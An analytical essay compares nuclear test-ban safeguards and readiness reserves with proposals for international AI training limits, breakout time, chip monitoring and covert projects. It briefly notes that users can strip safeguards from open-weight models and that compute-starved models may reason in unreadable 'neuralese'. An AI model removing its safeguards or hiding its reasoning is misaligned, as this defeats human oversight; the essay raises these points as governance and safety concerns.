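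The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, after long preparation and with almost no warning. Over the next two months it set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The American laboratories had kept working during the moratorium and had even added staff, so the United States was able to test underground two weeks after the first Soviet test. American tests in the atmosphere required ships, aircraft and Pacific islands, and did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption.

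The American capacity to resume testing thus failed as a deterrent. Soviet leaders could hardly have doubted that the United States would test again, and they went ahead anyway because they wanted the tests. The capacity worked better as insurance, though unevenly, since the laboratories were ready but the expedition to the Pacific was not.

In a televised address in March 1962, President Kennedy rejected a second moratorium on nuclear testing because he thought it was impossible in practice for the United States to stay constantly ready to resume. He argued that leading scientists in a free society would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay alert on standby. Engineers who train frontier models have at least as many other places to work as those scientists did.

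### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963

Eighteen months later Kennedy promised the Senate much of the readiness he had called impossible. Negotiators in Moscow had failed to agree on how to monitor underground explosions, so they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The chiefs reviewed it in August 1963 in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which sets four conditions for such a treaty:

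1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important technical advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
2. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
3. The United States must be able to leave without undue delay if it had reasonable evidence of a violation or saw its national interests in danger.
4. If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring enough advantages elsewhere to make up for it.

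The chiefs acknowledged that the treaty did not fully meet the first condition. They judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere, while the Soviets could probably close the gap in small weapons by testing underground. They supported the treaty anyway because they thought the United States was still clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war, and that the treaty might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They also thought that whatever the Soviets learned from secret tests would be a minor factor in the military balance.

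That last judgment is the hardest to apply to AI. Both sides already had nuclear arsenals in 1963, so a secret test would have improved an existing arsenal, whereas a secret AI project could put the cheater ahead, as in Gan's example. A defense ministry that applied the chiefs' second condition to an AI agreement would therefore need to be much more confident of catching a violation.

The chiefs were satisfied with the treaty's exit clause, which required 90 days' notice. But the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, sent to the defense secretary that July, warned that evidence of any violation that wasn't flagrant would probably always be somewhat ambiguous, and that the United States might struggle to justify leaving even when it was sure of a violation. The United States had this trouble in June with signs of Soviet atmospheric tests.

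To reduce the remaining risks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for four "safeguards", meaning steps the United States would take on its own. The country would test aggressively underground, keep modern laboratories that could retain their scientists, maintain the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting violations. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on all four. These assurances helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009).

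The safeguards did win support, but the most valuable of them allowed testing to continue underground. The chiefs had accepted a limit on where they tested, and weapons development went on. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official said that underground testing since 1963 had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible in their existing form.

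The readiness to resume atmospheric tests did not last. At first the government planned component tests and rehearsals to strengthen it, according to correspondence published by the State Department. But keeping the equipment ready was expensive, scientists were answering most of their questions with underground tests, and fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular. In 1976 the White House lowered the standard from prompt resumption to a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress prohibited any spending on it.

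The chiefs had half expected this. Their most serious reservation in 1963 was that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West and make governments less willing to pay for defense. A government that promises a reserve to win ratification has to keep funding it for decades without using it. The lapse did little harm in this case because the United States had found a substitute for the tests it had given up. An AI reserve could decay in the same way with no substitute available, and a rival might notice before the public did.

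### Giving up testing altogether

A complete ban was much harder for the military to accept. When the Carter administration considered one in 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that it was not in the country's interest and that the United States should at least avoid any unverified or unilateral moratorium, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). In 1990 the Senate approved the next testing treaties by 98 votes to 0. These again allowed underground explosions, up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and came with an updated list of safeguards.

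With the Cold War over, Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The Independent reported that he overruled the Pentagon, which had wanted to keep the right to conduct tests equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. In return, the military got new safeguards. In *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty With Documentation*, Clinton (1997) made these safeguards conditions of American participation.

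| Purpose | 1963 safeguards | 1997 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons effective | Aggressive underground testing | Stockpile stewardship, without nuclear explosions |
| Keep experts | Modern laboratories | Modern laboratories |
| Be able to resume | Facilities for prompt atmospheric tests | "Basic capability" to resume banned tests |
| Watch others | Better monitoring and intelligence | Monitoring research; worldwide intelligence (two safeguards) |
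| Be willing to leave | None (the treaty allowed exit on 90 days' notice) | Readiness to withdraw if a critical weapon could not be certified without testing |

*Stockpile stewardship* keeps old nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them. Scientists inspect aging warheads, take x-rays of imploding mock bomb cores, and use experiments to improve computer models of a nuclear explosion. Engineers replace worn parts while staying close to designs proven in earlier tests. Every year the secretaries of defense and energy must tell the president whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. If they could not vouch for a critical type without a test, the president would be prepared to leave the test ban treaty, which permits withdrawal on six months' notice.

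The United States also kept its Nevada test site and some of the skills needed to use it. In the mid-1990s it aimed to be able to test within two to three years of a presidential order, compared with the two weeks it had taken in 1961. Barry Hannah, who managed a Navy warhead program, later suggested to the Congressional Research Service that crews rehearse a test once a year by preparing a shaft and lowering a dummy device into it. He argued that the country was losing practical knowledge and would probably need to test in a hurry if it ever needed to test.

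General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the chiefs supported ratification with these safeguards. The Senate adopted the safeguards by unanimous consent, and Jesse Helms, a leader of the opposition, said his side had no problem with them. The Senate then rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Ratification required two-thirds.

Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests or detect every test by other countries. The Stockpile Stewardship Program was supposed to answer the first doubt, but when the Senate voted in 1999 it was only a few years old, and its largest laser was a decade from completion. By 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had sent the president 13 annual assessments that the stockpile needed no testing, but senators in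 1999 had only the program's promise to rely on. Partisanship also mattered a great deal, since all but four Republicans voted against the treaty and no Democrat did.

The Joint Chiefs backed both the 1963 and the 1996 treaties once they had their safeguards, so military leaders can accept limits on these terms, even a complete ban. Their support was not enough in 1999, when the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty, which would have stopped testing, after approving earlier treaties that let most of it continue. This suggests that the Senate gave more weight to how much testing a treaty ruled out than to how good the safeguards were, though there have been too few votes to be sure. A ceiling on AI training set near today's largest runs would be more like the 1963 treaty, while the far lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would be more like the 1996 ban.

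Nuclear stockpile stewardship has no obvious counterpart in AI. Weapons scientists could keep their skills by maintaining old designs, but frontier engineers keep theirs mainly by finding better ways to train models, and Scher and colleagues want to prohibit much of that work. A government could have its engineers rehearse restarts, run existing models and do safety research, but the closer this work came to frontier training, the more it would undermine the pause.

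Adding too many safeguards to an agreement can also lose it support. The Congressional Research Service imagined supporters of the test ban adding safeguards until they won the 67th and last vote they needed in the Senate. The package that won that vote might be so expensive, or conflict so much with disarmament, that the treaty's original supporters no longer wanted it. An AI reserve large enough to satisfy the most doubtful general could likewise drive away an AI agreement's original supporters.

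### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Some writers on disarmament went further and proposed that the ability to build nuclear weapons could replace the weapons themselves as a deterrent. Ford finds this idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 US government plan to put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. Because no guard force could have stopped a major power from seizing the plants on its own soil, the report proposed spreading them among several countries. If one country seized its plants, the others could seize theirs, and the first would gain little.

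The journalist Jonathan Schell developed this idea most fully in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Under the treaty he proposed, countries would abolish nuclear weapons but keep regulated preparations for making them, at an agreed level of readiness. Because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons, a violator would always face rivals who could make them too. Schell called this *weaponless deterrence*. "Factory would deter factory," he wrote, and blueprint would deter blueprint. McFarlane's review of the book, also titled *The Abolition* (1984), complained that Schell had simply continued the policy of deterrence along a route that military planners were likely to accept, but that is an advantage for anyone who needs the planners' consent.

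Schell argued in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if a great power such as Russia violated an abolition agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same problem, so the ability to resume frontier training might be the only penalty strong enough to matter.

*Virtual arsenals* are a less drastic version. In *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and a book he edited two years later, Mazarr proposed taking all nuclear weapons out of service by partly dismantling them, for example by removing the warheads from the missiles. The owners would keep the parts and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A 1993 RAND study had suggested keeping a small number of working weapons, backed by factories that could produce hundreds more within months.

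Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped shape Cold War thinking on deterrence, pointed out in a 1962 article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament that disarmed states could still race to rearm, and that their safety would depend on how much advantage a head start gave. If a small lead was decisive, each side would have to start rearming at the first sign that the other might.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, reasoned that as a major war approached, every responsible government would have to assume that its enemies were rebuilding their weapons, and would rebuild its own as fast as it could. The first to finish might bomb the other side's laboratories and factories, or threaten to bomb them unless the other side stopped and let inspectors in. Former nuclear powers would keep rearmament plans ready for immediate use, along with lists of each other's facilities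 to attack. Schelling expected "a nervous world" in which any war could become a nuclear war. He saw one possible way out if the rivals agreed to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections already in place.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that being first to rearm would bring less advantage than Schelling supposed, because destroying cities has rarely won wars and small nuclear arsenals are poor at defeating armies. In his view, great powers would have disarmed only after accepting this and settling their worst disputes, and they would also have arranged a quick conventional response to any violation. A government in such a world would have a plan to rearm but would weigh the disadvantages before using it.

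Bollfrass's reply works better for nuclear disarmament than for AI. The United States and China might agree to stop frontier training because both feared losing control of the technology, so an agreement would not show that they had settled their other disputes. A head start could also be worth more in AI, if each model helps its owner build the next. But a frontier training run takes months, and the resulting model must be deployed before it gives anyone a military advantage. A state that started a few weeks late would not face an immediate ultimatum, as it might from a neighbor with the first ten nuclear bombs.

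The debate is about which conditions would make a reserve safe. For virtual nuclear deterrence, Acton (2016) asks when states would have the least reason to rearm merely because they fear an adversary might. Schelling answered by first considering how much a head start would be worth. He also worried about how easily an enemy could destroy the means of rearming. Separating warheads from missiles gives an enemy more ways to disable the weapon. A reserve of AI chips in a few known warehouses would be similarly exposed, because an attacker could cut the power, destroy the buildings or sabotage the network equipment.

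Preparing to respond is the other danger. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling described how the railway mobilizations of 1914 were hard to stop once begun and dangerous to interrupt. Moving chips out of storage and recalling staff would look much the same whether a government was answering a breakout or starting one, so a false alarm could set off the race that the reserve was meant to prevent.

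### How much notice a state should give

A right to leave is the legal counterpart of a physical reserve. Finke surveyed how earlier treaties end and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a single state leaving early. They usually let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

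| Treaty | Notice to leave | States that gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, twice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | None |
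| START (1991) | 6 months | None |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | None |

(Finke gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but its Article X requires three.)

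Finke recommends a five-year agreement on AI, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

The four-month figure assumes that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center for them. The members should be free to resume training in time to stay ahead. Finke bases the figure on construction time, and the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. Four months would be fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier legal study. It is slightly longer than the 90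 days that satisfied the Joint Chiefs in 1963.

On this reasoning, the longest safe notice period is four months, and even that leaves no time to detect the construction and decide to leave. A member that needs six weeks to do both would not be free to train until six weeks after the newcomer is ready. That delay might be tolerable for a member with better methods and more experienced staff. Members would have more time if the newcomer were building a gigawatt-scale data center, since the fastest one planned is due to take a year.

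The estimate also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Finke assumes a limit high enough that a run would need about as much compute as one large American data center contributes to a frontier run today. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and about 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete a run that size in a month. A country could put that many chips in an existing building, so other states might have no construction to watch. Finke acknowledges that build times could fall if the agreement restricts smaller data centers.

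Notice is also meant to warn the states that stay. A short notice period helps a member respond to an outsider, but it also helps a member that wants to break out legally. If the agreement allows a reserve of finished data centers, that member could use the four months to recall staff and prepare its data, then start training the day after the notice period ends. To keep up, the other members would need reserves at least as ready. Build times matter much less here because the leaving state has already built what it needs.

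A notice period restrains only a state that respects it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day of notice remained. A state that runs a covert project gives no notice, though the general law of treaties lets the other parties suspend their own obligations if the breach is serious.

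Finke would leave out the right of withdrawal if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke's reasons are the disputes over how states left the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed no early exit. That success was limited, since Japan gave notice as soon as it usefully could and naval competition resumed. Defense ministries would probably object to having no right of withdrawal. In 1963 the U.S. Joint Chiefs wanted a way out of the test ban treaty if the Soviet Union cheated or the national interest was in danger, whether or not any third country was catching up. A state that gave up the legal right to leave would also have more reason to insist on keeping its chips.

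## The case for limiting or removing the capacity

Scher and colleagues would let a state leave their agreement after giving 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year, the state would have to send every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country, or disable both under supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement, says in its *Summary* (2026) that this is meant to ensure the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with withdrawal terms this strict.

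The view behind this clause is nearly the opposite of the Joint Chiefs'. A state that keeps everything it needs for frontier training can break its promise within months, and its rivals know it. On this view, an agreement has to govern the capacity as well as the training runs, so that cheating takes long enough for others to notice and stop it. The institute's draft would put most of the capacity under international supervision and take it away from any state that leaves. The September 2026 proposal, which borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal, would instead limit the capacity according to how long a breakout would take.

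### What the institute's draft would prohibit

The draft's ceiling for new training runs is 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025, and some models near the frontier had already passed the ceiling by then, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep using models from before the agreement, however large, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code against a list of permitted techniques.

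According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the limits apply to compute because a developer can calculate it before a run begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. MIRI concedes that setting the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP is a gamble that this is too little compute to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins.

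Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities and register the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and ask permission before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the limit on unmonitored hardware roughly matches the point at which monitoring of training begins. But MIRI admits that nobody could reliably police a limit of 16. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents but think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

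Chip factories could keep working under supervision. The United States and China, the first members of the draft's governing council, could cap yearly output to stop a state from stockpiling chips for a quick breakout. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues think restricting these countries is essential, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only six months, and if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in perhaps two years.

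The draft limits research because better methods would gradually make its other limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would take less than six years for a training run at the draft's ceiling to match Grok 4, which used 500 times as much compute. A later post by MIRI suggested that the compute required to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten that to about 18 months. The draft bans or controls work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips, but allows research on applications such as medical diagnosis.

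A state would still hold a good deal after all this, at least until it left.

| Part of the capacity | While the state is a member | After it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | All of them, with larger clusters under monitoring | Only clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Chip factories | In operation under supervision | Advanced equipment gone or disabled |
| Staff | Still in the country, but barred from frontier research | Still in the country, with older skills |
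| Data | All of it | All of it |
| Methods | Everything known when the agreement began | The same, plus anything found in secret |
| Stored models | Usable, with limited further training | Probably copies, with few chips to run them on |

The draft sets strict limits on training but lets a state that stays in the agreement keep most of its hardware. The chips would be running existing models for customers, and a government could expel the inspectors and switch the chips to training. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would exceed the draft's limit on training compute in about seven hours. States would obey the limit mainly because inspectors were watching and other states might act. The draft's technical body could make the switch harder by slowing the connections between chips, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model.

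Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout might take a decade or more if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They doubt that the extra time is worth losing every service that runs on the chips, because they think inspectors can track the hardware and check how its owners use it.

Staff are harder to remove than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They suggest that inspectors track where these people work, and point to a center founded in 1994 that found peaceful jobs for former Soviet nuclear researchers. Such jobs might keep engineers out of a covert project, but the engineers would still remember how to train a frontier model, and their government would know where to find them.

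### A ceiling set by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal sets a minimum breakout time of two to three years, meaning the time needed to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. It defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without human help or could enable a biological attack on people.

The ceiling has to be well below the danger level because better models speed up the work on their successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last tenth of the way to a dangerous model takes three months, and that each earlier tenth takes a third longer than the one after it. A team starting at 80% would need seven months, and a team starting at 60% about 19. Keeping the breakout time above two years would require a ceiling of about 50%, even if a model at 80% were itself harmless.

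The author also wants a margin for error and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. By the same ratio, a target of two years could yield eight months. That is less than the year the author thinks governments need to react, so the argument supports the upper end of the range.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by reducing the number of chips that any one organization may hold. For example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 might give about the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The Iran deal similarly limited both enriched uranium and centrifuges, but engineers could calculate the resulting breakout time from a formula. Nobody has such a formula for AI. Halving a team's chips might not double its breakout time if its progress depended more on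 people and ideas.

In September the author thought AI able to improve itself was one to two years away at the current pace. A freeze at the existing frontier would then leave a margin of at most two years, which is why the proposal may require developers to delete models they already have. The author's instinct was to destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion is possible in principle because the public uses these models over the internet and does not hold the weights. Deleting them would also hold back competitors that use distillation to stay within a generation or two of the frontier.

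Deleting a model would achieve less if the developer kept everything else. Its engineers would know that the design worked, and with the same chips and data they could train the model again without repeating the failed experiments. How long retraining took would depend largely on how many chips the agreement left them. A defense ministry would probably find deletion one of the hardest terms to accept, because its country would lose its best model and have to trust that its rival had kept no copy.

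The supervising authority might also have to lower the ceiling later. In another of the author's examples, an agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority should then consider having Model 8 destroyed and permitting only Model 7, to keep about the same distance from danger. If someone instead publishes the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority cannot undo the release, so it should reduce the number of chips each organization may hold. If methods keep improving threefold a year despite the agreement, the authority would have to cut that number by about two-thirds every year to compensate.

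Governments would resist such cuts. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government that had just lost its best model because of someone else's leak might well refuse to give up another model.

### The floor set by public weights

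No agreement can recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, other organizations can host and modify the model themselves. These *open-weight* models give every country a minimum level of latent training capacity, and that minimum is now close to the frontier.

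In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model so far, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached. By that measure, on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag seems longer in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Semafor article adds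 that users can remove the models' safeguards.

Deletion can achieve only a limited amount because public models would remain. If every developer deleted every model stronger than the best public one, AI capabilities would go back by roughly three to seven months. The September proposal requires two to three years, and its author thought that one to two remained. Deletion would make up the difference only under fairly optimistic assumptions, and any remaining time would have to come from cuts in chips.

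Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using public models, but their limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training applies to these models too. They also limit an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so it would fit only in compressed form, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies would need monitored chips. Enforcement would be weaker for a single copy. Sixteen H100s could add 10^23 FLOP of training to a smaller public model in about ten weeks, and inspectors might never find the chips.

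The floor will also keep rising until an agreement takes effect. A government that expected to lose its best models might even encourage its companies to publish them first, which would preserve a copy for the government and everyone else.

### Answering a breakout without a reserve

In Gan's model, the threat to resume training deters cheating, and a state that cannot resume training cannot make that threat. The draft also fails the Joint Chiefs' condition that a country should be able to leave without undue delay, since leaving takes a year and the country loses its chips.

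If a state cheats on the agreement, Scher and colleagues want other states to stop it rather than race it. Those states would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb the cheater's facilities. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it stayed within the agreement's rules. The draft agreement would gather chips in declared facilities partly because states can more easily watch and disable them there.

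This threat might deter a small country without a powerful ally, although carrying it out can cause inspectors to lose access, as it did in Iran. The threat is far less convincing between the United States and China. The draft's council decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated, and the accuser might then have to act alone against a nuclear power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave these decisions to a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote.

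Scher and colleagues mention penalties that would not require an attack. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Either measure would immediately disable a cheater's hardware, unless the cheater had found a way around it.

A complying state would be somewhat less helpless than the objection implies, because it would still have its chips if it withdrew. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might weigh the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first. Their draft therefore leaves each member an informal reserve, which it could use only by breaking the agreement.

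The September proposal relies instead on a long breakout time. If a breakout takes 24 months and the other side notices after six, it has 18 months to apply pressure or use force. But if it only restarts its own training, from the same ceiling and with as many chips, it will finish six months after the violator. A long breakout time is therefore much more useful to a state that can stop its rival than to one that can only resume its own training.

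### Hidden chips after everyone else has stopped

A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little if other countries were openly training models with millions, but it could become the most advanced in the world if nobody else were training. A defender of Plan A raised this problem in reply to a suggestion that governments dismantle the whole chip industry. In the defender's scenario, a project hidden since 2030 makes its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient by 2040 and comes within a few years of automating AI research, while governments are still negotiating how to restart. The defender was not sure which plan would handle covert projects better.

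The draft might be quite safe or useless, depending on how many chips go uncounted. A member of the institute's team guessed in November 2025 that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would. At 40% of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years on 10,000 H100-equivalents and one month on 500,000, assuming the owner could connect all the chips without being discovered.

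Supporters of removal reply that hidden stocks would shrink, because chips wear out and a cheater would struggle to replace them. Large sites also use enough power to attract attention. But a cheater would keep its methods and could improve them on clusters too small for the draft to monitor. Early research cited by the institute's team suggests that about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power to develop than 16 H100s provide, although testing new methods at full scale would take many more chips.

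Governments that had stopped their own frontier training would also have little idea of what a covert project could do. International authorities could find out by running a closely supervised project with about as many chips as they thought a cheater might have. The institute's team has discussed this idea without taking a firm position. Such a project would in effect be a small reserve under international control, and if it succeeded it would produce the kind of model that the agreement exists to prevent.

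## The case for more computing power under a threat of mutual destruction

The AI Futures Project, like MIRI, fears a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. But it proposes that the world build far more AI chips during an agreement, in places where a rival could destroy them. *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026, presents this proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan includes a reserve, mainly to settle what each country would have left if the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed everything else.

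In the scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Training stops while the two governments count their chips and set up monitoring, which is ready in 2030. Companies then train steadily stronger models until the mid-2030s and stop again at about the level of the most gifted humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. The resulting models spend several years working out how to make stronger ones safe, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

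### Data centers within a rival's reach

Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could take joint control of new supply fairly easily. They would then find the existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling access to them, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

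Under Plan A, almost all American data centers would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and almost all Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips in each country's data centers would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would cut off the messages and destroy the data centers, and the United States could do the same to China. The project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed that states deter each other by sabotaging AI projects without any agreement, but under Plan A each side would agree in advance to be vulnerable.

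In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader objected that Mongolia's grid can supply only about two gigawatts, roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. A co-author replied that data centers on this scale would need new power plants anyway, so the builders might as well put the plants in Mongolia too.

The chips in cold storage would stay out of a rival's reach. Forethought puts the United States' share of them at 80%, China's at 8% and everyone else's at 12%, the same shares as before the deal. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of the compute in use, China 20% and others 45%. America's ten-to-one lead over China would therefore shrink to less than two to one while the deal lasted, and return if both sides carried out their threats.

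In 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to resume tests promptly if the Soviet Union cheated. Hardware in cold storage would be little use for such a quick response, because the working data centers would soon have far more computing power. At the growth rates the project expects, a reserve as large as the world's stock of compute in 2030 would be about 1% of the world total by 2033 and 0.01% by 2040. The reserve would matter only once the working data centers were gone. An American defense ministry could see it as a guarantee that a failed deal would return the country to roughly its old position in hardware.

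### Why the authors prefer chips to methods

The project wants most of the progress under its deal to come from compute rather than better methods, because governments can destroy chips but cannot take back a method once it has leaked. A covert AI program has few chips but can use any leaked method. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author called limiting such leaks a main reason for relying on compute.

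The choice also affects safety. A developer with plenty of compute can run a very large model that reasons in ordinary words, which people can check. A developer short of compute has more reason to use a smaller model that reasons in *neuralese*, internal numbers that people cannot read directly. Forethought is critical of Plan A but considers this a major advantage of adding compute.

The plan's requirement to publish new methods is meant to slow research as well as expose it, since a company gains less from a discovery its competitors can copy. But a reader pointed out that the first company to use a method would still have an advantage for a while. Another reader reported that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, had conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do much of the slowing. Dean was responding to the argument that freedom to publish attracts researchers.

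Regulators might struggle to slow progress in methods. One critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company publishing too few details of a new technique. In this scenario, American officials take months to raise the matter, other companies copy the technique in the meantime, and nobody thinks it worth a diplomatic crisis. The critic doubted that regulation could slow progress in methods by more than half, but was much more confident that governments could control chips and factories. The authors accept that some progress in methods will continue, partly because safety research produces it as a side effect.

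### The project's estimates of failure

The AI Futures Project estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, and about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously decays within ten years.

The first estimate depends on how many chips a government could hide. Most chips are in data centers that are too large and use too much power to conceal, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project expects a covert Chinese program to have about 0.5% of the world's compute.

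There is some reason to doubt the sales records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Under Plan A, Beijing would have agreed to help find such chips, but a government running a covert project would know which records to falsify.

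Ordinary computers would be a poor substitute because no government could secretly recruit enough of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the project estimates that training one frontier model on linked consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

With so few chips, a covert effort would be slow. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so open research has about 200 times as much compute. The project estimates that a tenfold increase in compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast, so the covert team would need about 40 years to match one year of open research. Published methods would shorten that considerably. A reader took the branch to imply that the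 covert effort would reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the deal's members did.

A much more efficient method could change this calculation. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than frontier models have been rare, and that they would be more worrying if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. Plan A might do this, because by the later 2030s it would have billions of expert-level AIs at work, many of them on AI safety, and safety research also produces new methods.

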